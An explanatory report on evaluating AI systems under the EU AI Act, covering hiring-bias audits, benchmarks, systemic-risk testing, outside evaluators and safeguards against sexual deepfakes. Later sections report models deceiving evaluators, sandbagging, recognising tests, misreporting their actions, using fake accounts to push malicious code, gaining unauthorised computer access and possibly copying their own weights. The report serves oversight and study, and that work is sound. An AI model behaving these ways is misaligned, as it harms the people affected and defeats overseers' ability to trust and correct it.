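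The descriptive words in the CVs explain much of the gap in salary estimates. The male version of a CV might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, Keita and colleagues paired male names with the "female" words and female names with the "male" words. The "male" words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronoun detectably raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap. A test that changes only the name would miss the effect of the wording, although real applicants may well differ in how they describe themselves.

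Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable preference. They sent five more recent models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage, asking them to rate, rank or decide on applicants. The main analysis contained 36 comparisons between ethnic groups or sexes. With that many independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 remained significant.

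The researchers also measured how large a ranking penalty their test could have missed. By extending the hiring experiment, they ruled out any penalty larger than 0.052 places, but the loan and triage rankings were too imprecise to support a similar conclusion. Listing an applicant first raised their ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any the researchers found for ethnicity or sex.

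The experiments differ in too many ways to establish whether newer models are less biased. Keita and colleagues used mostly older models and asked about pay, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer. A DeepSeek model in the pay experiment suggested higher salaries for men, whereas another DeepSeek version favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic profiles for each field. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another hiring audit, cites several studies in which the format and wording of a request changed the results.

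A provider should test its own product in the form its customers will use. The CV-screening assistant gives scores and explanations, so the firm cannot rely on an experiment with yes-or-no answers, even if it used the same model. Published results also transfer poorly to Europe because most rely on American names and categories. An assistant for Germany and Austria would need a test with, for example, Turkish and Polish names.

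### Why free text is harder to score

A firm can count yes-or-no decisions directly, but it has to turn explanations into numbers using a word list, a classifier, another language model or human readers. Any of these can be biased or inaccurate.

Keita and colleagues found that the models described women with more adjectives suggesting warmth and men with more adjectives suggesting assertiveness. But the models had often repeated words from the CV. When the researchers removed the words that differed between the two versions of the CV, the gap shrank sharply.

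Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial CVs. Each CV appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of ethnicity and sex. Three sentences of each summary gave facts from the CV, and the fourth was an assessment of how well the applicant suited the job. The average length and tone of the summaries hardly depended on the name.

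Nghiem and colleagues then asked two models to score applicants from 1 to 10 based on different texts. The table shows how often the same applicant passed under one name but not the other, with a pass mark of 6. The Gemma model had written these summaries.

| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence of assessment | 8.8% | 10.2% |
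| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the CV, some ethnic groups scored consistently lower. When they read only the one-sentence assessment, the differences between group averages almost disappeared, but individual results became less stable. An audit that compared only group averages would have passed this system, even though an applicant's name could still decide the result, in no consistent direction. This violates counterfactual fairness, the principle that a person's result should not change if only a protected characteristic changes.

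Much of the instability had little to do with the names themselves. Of the sentences that changed unusually strongly with the name, between 72% and 88% also changed unusually strongly when the researchers repeated the request with the same name. A provider can therefore find many unstable cases without knowing anyone's ethnicity, by running each CV twice, and send them to a person for review. Language models judged the sentences in this experiment, so it does not show how recruiters would react to them.

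### COMPL-AI and the benchmark approach

The experiments above test one use in depth. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare many models with little effort. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the first comprehensive attempt to translate the Act into benchmarks for language models. It starts from six ethical principles in a recital of the Act, derives technical requirements from the corresponding articles and assigns existing benchmarks to each requirement.

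The suite's bias tests include a benchmark of ambiguous stories and questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Its discrimination tests measure whether a model's prediction of a person's income depends on that person's sex, and whether the model's recommendations change with protected characteristics. Its robustness tests include knowledge questions with spelling mistakes, dialect or different wording. The suite converts each result to a score from 0 to 1 and takes an unweighted average.

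The twelve models in the 2024 experiment, among them GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several Llama models, scored between 0.72 and 0.84 overall but only 0.58 to 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Qwen1.5-72B's average of 0.60 in that category conceals a wide gap between its scores for avoiding stereotypes (0.84) and non-discrimination (0.37). The model was also among the better ones on general ability, so skill at other tasks did not guarantee fairness.

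Every model received full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect whether any had memorised such data. Guldimann and colleagues wrote that they could not turn scores into conclusions about compliance without concrete standards. They nevertheless concluded that none of the models fully complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little. This judgement concerned reporting in 2024, before the duties for general-purpose models applied.

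The creators later used the suite to test smaller models distilled from DeepSeek. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute and one of the creators, announced "significant compliance gaps". LatticeFlow AI, the company involved, reported good results on toxic content but weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias. The 2024 paper did not justify the word "compliance", and LatticeFlow AI has a commercial interest in such evaluations.

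The project has since moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The update is meant to keep the benchmarks difficult for new models and to cover the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, according to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. Old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. The project has added much harder tests of general ability, but it still lists the same two discrimination benchmarks as in 2024.

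### Can a provider trust a benchmark?

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues against relying on benchmarks because there is a fundamental mismatch between what they measure and what the Act requires. It also warns of leakage, where a developer includes test questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model can then score well by remembering answers.

A benchmark score describes a model, but Article 9 requires a test of the system, with its instructions and filters, for its intended purpose, such as hiring. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, which found negligible bias in benchmark answers but much more in advice on salary negotiations. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once a hiring task contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage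 points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, 89% of the free answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked all these applicants equally, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the comparisons were disguised by having the applicants also differ in quality, only 2% of the free answers mentioned such a test.

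Defenders of benchmarks reasonably reply that test designers can keep questions secret, replace old ones and disguise comparisons among realistic cases. A small firm can also use a benchmark to compare ten models before choosing one, whereas it could hardly run ten full experiments. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks, so the legislators evidently saw a use for them.

These replies support using benchmarks as a first filter. A poor score is a good reason to look more closely or choose another model, but a good score is weak evidence about a particular product. For the pre-release test, the screening firm needs CVs like those its customers receive, the exact instructions it will ship and a set of cases that it did not use to improve the assistant.

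Even a well-designed test supports only a narrow claim. The firm might be able to say, with 95% confidence, that in this version of the assistant the gap between men and women is below 3 points at a score of 70. The claim does not extend to an employer that invites only applicants above 90, to older women as a separate group, or to next month's model. It also does not cover how the recruiter uses the scores, since they may ignore them or follow them too closely.

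Some harms arise only from the combined effect of many products. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes an experiment with 121,600 requests per model on race, sex and age, and concludes that biases shared by different models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion. If many employers use tools with the same small bias, they may all reject the same applicants, and a provider testing only its own tool would not notice.

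### Test results and non-discrimination law

The Act does not replace EU non-discrimination law, which already applies to employers that use AI in hiring. Under that law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, although the law allows some exceptions, such as for genuine occupational requirements and certain differences in treatment based on age.

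A gap in selection rates resembles evidence of indirect discrimination. The employer might defend the 6-point gap by showing that the assistant looks for skills the job requires. A score that falls when only the name changes looks more like direct discrimination, and it is hard to imagine a legitimate reason for it. A small effect in a counterfactual test can therefore be legally more serious than a large gap in selection rates.

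EU law has no general numeric threshold for either kind. The "four-fifths rule" comes from 1978 US guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The assistant's ratio is exactly 0.80, so it would just meet the rule, but would have failed if the assistant had selected one fewer woman. Even in the United States this is a rule of thumb, and an EU provider has no legal basis for treating it as a safe limit.

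The EU's Court of Justice looks at the circumstances. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about UK protection against unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a length-of-employment condition, a gap of 8.5 points and a ratio of 0.89. The Court said the difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The assistant's gap is smaller in points but proportionally larger, so the judgment does not settle the matter.

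Correcting a gap carries its own legal risk. If the firm equalised selection rates by adding a few points to every woman's score, it would treat men less favourably because of their sex, which EU law permits only within narrow limits. A model that favours women or minorities carries the same risk. The firm would do better to remove the cause of the gap, such as an instruction that rewards uninterrupted employment when the job does not require it.

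Test results may also matter in court. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Passing a dated test with a limit fixed in advance would help the employer, though not conclusively, and a failed test could help the applicant. Rejected applicants rarely see the results, however. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that an applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or on what criteria, but that a national court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information.

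## Evaluating the most capable models for systemic risk

The tests described so far measure how a finished product treats the people it assesses. The provider of a model with systemic risk must look more broadly at the worst that people could do with the model and at what the model might do without being asked. These duties already apply to new models that exceed the compute threshold or that the Commission has designated.

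### The four duties in Article 55

*Article 55* adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model has. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
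- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

In an adversarial test, often called red-teaming, testers try to make the model do something harmful, for example by disguising a forbidden request as part of a story. They change their approach until something works, so the number of failures they find does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but finding none does not rule one out, because other testers or more time might have revealed it.

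Article 55 does not specify which tests a provider must run or what result is good enough. Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups.

### The framework

A provider that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk for all its models. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, which level of risk it accepts, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

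| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access within five business days of its approval. |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again before certain updates |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report |
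| Updated Model Report | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Review of the framework | Within 12 months of release, or earlier if there is reason to doubt it |

Suppose the company with the 400-billion-parameter model notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 June. It must approve its framework by 29 March. If it brings the release forward to 1 April, the deadline becomes 18 March.

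### Which risks the provider must assess

The Code names four risks that a provider must always assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or making an attack or accident much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
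| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including risks to privacy, mental health, the environment, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The provider lists the risks its model could pose, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It then develops scenarios of how the harm from each systemic risk might occur.

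### Is discrimination a systemic risk?

A provider must consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. The chapter then does not require the provider to evaluate discrimination as a risk in its own right. Samwald and colleagues list "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, and their definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but neither creates a general duty to test for bias.

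A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model.

The argument for requiring companies to assess the risk of discrimination rests on the Act itself. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and safety. Recital 110, which the Code cites as a basis for its list of four compulsory risks, includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping the list short, so a voluntary code arguably should not let them decide whether to assess this risk.

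The defence relies on the first part of the definition, because bias is not specific to powerful models. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model favoured White names, while some newer ones showed no clear preference. If weak models discriminate too, rules for the strongest models will miss much of the problem, and duties for hiring tools and other high-risk systems fit it better. Providers also have limited time before release. The Code treats harm that is hard to reverse as a characteristic of systemic risk, and a biological attack would be much harder to reverse than a biased ranking.

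This argument is convincing for bias in general but less so for the most widely used models, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's reach. When many hiring tools are built on one model, they share its biases, and the model's provider is in the best position to notice the pattern. The provider would therefore struggle to justify dismissing the risk without measuring it. The AI Office can check the provider's reasoning because the Model Report must describe how the provider identified risks.

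### What counts as a good evaluation

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk. Benchmarks can show what a model knows, while task-based tests require it to complete a piece of work, such as finding a fault in a program. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who use it with those who do not. Researchers can also build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a particular fault, and check whether their tests detect the fault. The provider must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tests can find only the faults that somebody anticipated.

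Every evaluation in the full assessment must meet three standards. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and test questions that were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get a consistent result under the same conditions.

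A model may also fail a task because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. The Code therefore requires elicitation, which means technical work to do this, such as giving the model tools, more computing time or further training. The testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and the way the provider expects customers to use the model. Elicitation can change a result considerably. For example, a model with a 20% chance of completing a task in one attempt has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker may well try ten times, so a test with one attempt per task would greatly understate the risk.

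The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The provider must give it adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria where such tiers are unsuitable. It must then apply a safety margin that allows for errors in the tests, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that attackers may get around.

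Suppose the company decides that a model reaches its next cyber tier if it completes 50% of a set of simulated intrusions, and the model completes 38%. The company's earlier tests underestimated its models by up to 15 percentage points, so it adds 15 points to the score as a margin. This brings the score to 53%, so the company treats the model as having reached the tier and adds the safeguards its framework requires. With a margin of 10 points, the score would have been 48% and the safeguards would not have been needed. The figures are fictional, but the Code lets the provider choose the tier, the test and the margin, subject to scrutiny by the AI Office.

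If the risk is not acceptable, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The rule covers developing and using the model as well as releasing it, so it still applies to a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own staff.

### Safeguards and security

The provider chooses its safeguards, which can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, or giving access to a few vetted customers first. The safeguards must be robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them, and the provider must consider how it distributes the model. A filter on the provider's own servers may work well, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without the filter, and the provider cannot recall the copies.

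Cybersecurity matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards. Under the Code, providers should plan for several kinds of attacker, including outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Providers must also guard against insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights or sabotage training. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

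After release, the provider has to report serious incidents involving its model. The Code normally allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It allows 15 days for other serious harm, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider could therefore have to report a serious case of discrimination even if it had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

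### The Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and any available reports by outside evaluators, and describe the evaluation methods, the safeguards and their limitations, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

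For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help a reader understand the test but are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If something goes wrong in 1% of runs, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must also include runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

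The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. But the Code does not require the provider to wait for the Office's approval, so a model can be on sale before anyone there has read the report. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Outside evaluators and similar models

The provider must test the model and also have qualified outside evaluators test it before release. According to Samwald and colleagues, an evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and if the provider does not control its conclusions. They do not explain whether a fee from the provider counts as financial dependence. An evaluator with only a few possible customers may well hesitate to criticise one of them.

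Outside evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the tests. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

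There are two exceptions to outside testing before release. One applies if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For that, the provider must show three things:

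- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

This status also exempts the provider from giving outside evaluators access to the model after release, reporting on it every six months and publishing the summary. The status makes sense for a small version of a model that the provider has already assessed thoroughly. One weakness is that a model released before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reason to consider it unsafe. The comparison also relies on quick benchmarks, which measure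 ability better than they measure a tendency to deceive.

### Who signed, and what companies do

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. The Commission considers the Safety and Security chapter relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it has little relevance to many of the 21 companies.

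Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to compare company practice with the Code using whatever else companies disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI showed that internal tests can stop a release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to report accurately what it had done.

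The decision was consistent with the Code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks, although OpenAI cited its own standards rather than EU law. A failed test is also more credible than a passed one when the company that publishes the failure loses money because of it. But the case does not show how many problems such tests miss, and outsiders cannot tell how close other models came to the same limit.

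### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, reveal more about the quality of the evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, and these resemble the justification in a Model Report. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

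Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

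If the conclusion depends mainly on limited capabilities, it becomes less secure with every more capable model. METR's reviews of another risk, the automation of AI research, show how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a limit. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. A provider that defines its tiers by a saturated test can no longer tell how far above them a model is.

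The reviews also differ from what the Code expects of outside evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing but could have vetoed publication, whereas under the Code evaluators control the publication of their findings. That rule, however, concerns tests of a model, and this was a review of a company's argument.

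METR later had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic supplied extensive internal evidence, but redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published version to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas the AI Office could in principle examine unredacted evidence in a Model Report.

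Preparing for outside review can also help a developer find incidents it has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but overlooked another set, which it noticed only while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

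### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can matter even if the model has no secret plan, because the model may have learned from its training data what tests look like and which answers testers prefer.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. In situations it takes to be real, it misbehaves at rate r. The testers then observe a rate of only (1 − a) × r. If they find no misbehaviour in n independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n becomes:

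r ≤ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − a)]

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on r after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | No limit: the runs provide no evidence about r |

This is a pessimistic case, because a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. But testers usually cannot reliably measure how often a model recognises a test. They can count how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning, yet it may recognise one without mentioning it. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

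Suppose a new model takes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, but mentions more often in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The tests alone cannot show whether the model behaves better in general or only when it recognises a test.

Even specialists with direct access to test results can disagree about how to explain them. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed on whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

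The Code requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, including by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, look in the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognises a test, and compare test results with behaviour in real use. Realistic tests also carry risks. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

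Tests before release can establish that a model has a dangerous ability much more firmly than they can rule one out. A model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has shown that it has the skill, but one that fails may lack the skill, have had poor tools or too few attempts, or have deliberately held back, which is known as sandbagging.

Some of the most useful evidence becomes available only after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR's confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A provider that writes its Model Report before release lacks this evidence, though it can obtain some by first giving access to a limited group of customers. The Code lists such staged access as an example of a safeguard.

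## Testing safeguards against banned sexual images, and marking AI output

Two of the Act's rules apply to generative products whether or not they are high-risk or run on one of the most capable models. The first bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Both have applied in full since 2 December 2026.

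### How the ban came about

The ban followed worldwide outrage earlier in 2026 over nude images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had produced of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). In a joint statement in February, 61 privacy authorities singled out image and video generators built into widely accessible social media platforms, and the possible harm to children, the trade publication Biometric Update reported.

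In March, members of the European Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" systems to their version of the amendment, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the plan on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that the images these systems produce overwhelmingly affect women and have a silencing effect that limits democratic participation, but that the ban must spare legitimate uses.

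### What the ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers images, video, audio and similar material that realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Consent must be explicit and relate to the generation itself, so a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to an edited nude version. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in EU criminal law, regardless of consent.

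Recital 12 of the amendment explains the limits of point (ba). A credible likeness of someone's face, voice or body counts as realistic even if the setting is absurd, but a cartoon does not. The ban does not cover a partly nude picture that shows no intimate parts or explicit activity. Under Article 5(1b), a system may brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, as long as it does not expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity shown.

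Testers need these boundaries to decide what counts as a failure. Two people may well disagree about a borderline picture, so a provider should write its labelling rules before the test and have more than one person label the difficult cases.

### The test in Article 5(1a)

A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system whose intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material, such as an app advertised for undressing strangers. A service for adults who want such images of themselves can be lawful, but under recital 12 its provider should collect consent reliably and be able to prove it.

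A provider whose system has a different purpose breaks the ban only if two things are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

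If an image generator can draw realistic bodies and edit uploaded portraits, its provider will struggle to deny that somebody would foreseeably try to combine the two. The word "reproducible" probably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again, but a provider would need repeated tests to show that a result was a one-off.

The case will therefore usually depend on the safeguards. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. Article 5 does not require providers to test their systems or keep records, but a provider would probably need test results to show that its safeguards meet this standard.

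The recital is also more lenient than the article, because "sufficiently" reducing the likelihood of the output is a weaker standard than "reliably" preventing it. The lenient reading is more realistic for a system that millions of people can use, but a recital cannot override an article. The Commission may clarify this in its guidelines on the ban, but providers have to comply in the meantime. The Commission is consulting on a draft of the guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

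The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary advertisements with an image generator that has inadequate safeguards does not violate Article 5, even if the generator's provider does.

### Measuring whether the safeguards hold

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, and a provider can measure something about each of them.

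| Safeguard in recital 12 | What a provider could measure |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Share of sexual images left in a sample of the training data |
| Refusal training | Share of prohibited requests that the model refuses with all filters switched off |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Change in the failure rate when the provider adds them |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Share of prohibited requests stopped before generation |
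| Content classification and filtering | Share of prohibited images caught, and share of lawful images blocked by mistake |
| Usage restrictions | Whether excluded users and functions stay excluded |
| Abuse detection | Share of simulated abusive accounts noticed, and the time this takes |
| Notice and action | Time from a complaint to a correction |

Measuring each safeguard separately cannot replace testing the whole product. If a guardrail misses 5% of prohibited requests and an output filter misses 4% of prohibited images, 0.2% of attempts succeed only if the two fail independently. If the requests that get past the guardrail also tend to produce images that are harder to detect, the filter might miss 40% of them, and the true rate would be 2%.

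The following invented results come from adversarial tests of an image generator. The testers used photographs of adult volunteers who had explicitly consented to having the images generated.

| Function | Attempts | Prohibited outputs, first version | Prohibited outputs after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a description | 3,000 | 6 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Edit of an uploaded photograph | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 9 (0.3%) |
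| Video from a photograph | 500 | 40 (8%) | 5 (1%) |

After the fixes, 14 of 6,500 attempts succeed overall, or about 0.2%, but the rate for the video function is still 1%. Because the video function was tested with only 500 attempts, its true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.3%, even if the attempts were typical of real misuse. At a rate of 1%, abusers who made 20,000 attempts a month would get 200 videos. The provider could release the picture functions and hold back the video function until it had improved the safeguards.

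The last column is also too favourable if the testers only repeated their old attempts, because the provider designed its fixes to stop those. The provider should repeat them to check that the fixes work, and then have testers who do not know what the fixes are make new attempts.

A success rate is hard to interpret without a list of what the testers tried. Recital 12 covers known and reasonably foreseeable ways around the safeguards, unless they require significant technical modification. The provider can compile a confidential list from abuse reports, published research and its testers' ideas, and record how often it tested each item and why it left any out. An authority could then look for obvious omissions.

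No rule sets an acceptable failure rate. The benchmark is the state of the art, so a rate of 1% might be adequate if comparable products do no better, but inadequate if most achieve 0.1%. An authority can make this comparison only if it runs the same test on several products.

Providers also need to count the lawful requests that their safeguards block. Recital 12 lists virtual clothes fitting and medical applications such as mammograms among the uses the ban does not cover. A filter that blocked every picture of skin would score perfectly in the table above but make such products unusable.

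The provider must also correct misuse after release, so it needs a record of fixes. A useful entry would give the date of the complaint, the version affected, the cause, the change, and the result of a new test to check whether the change worked.

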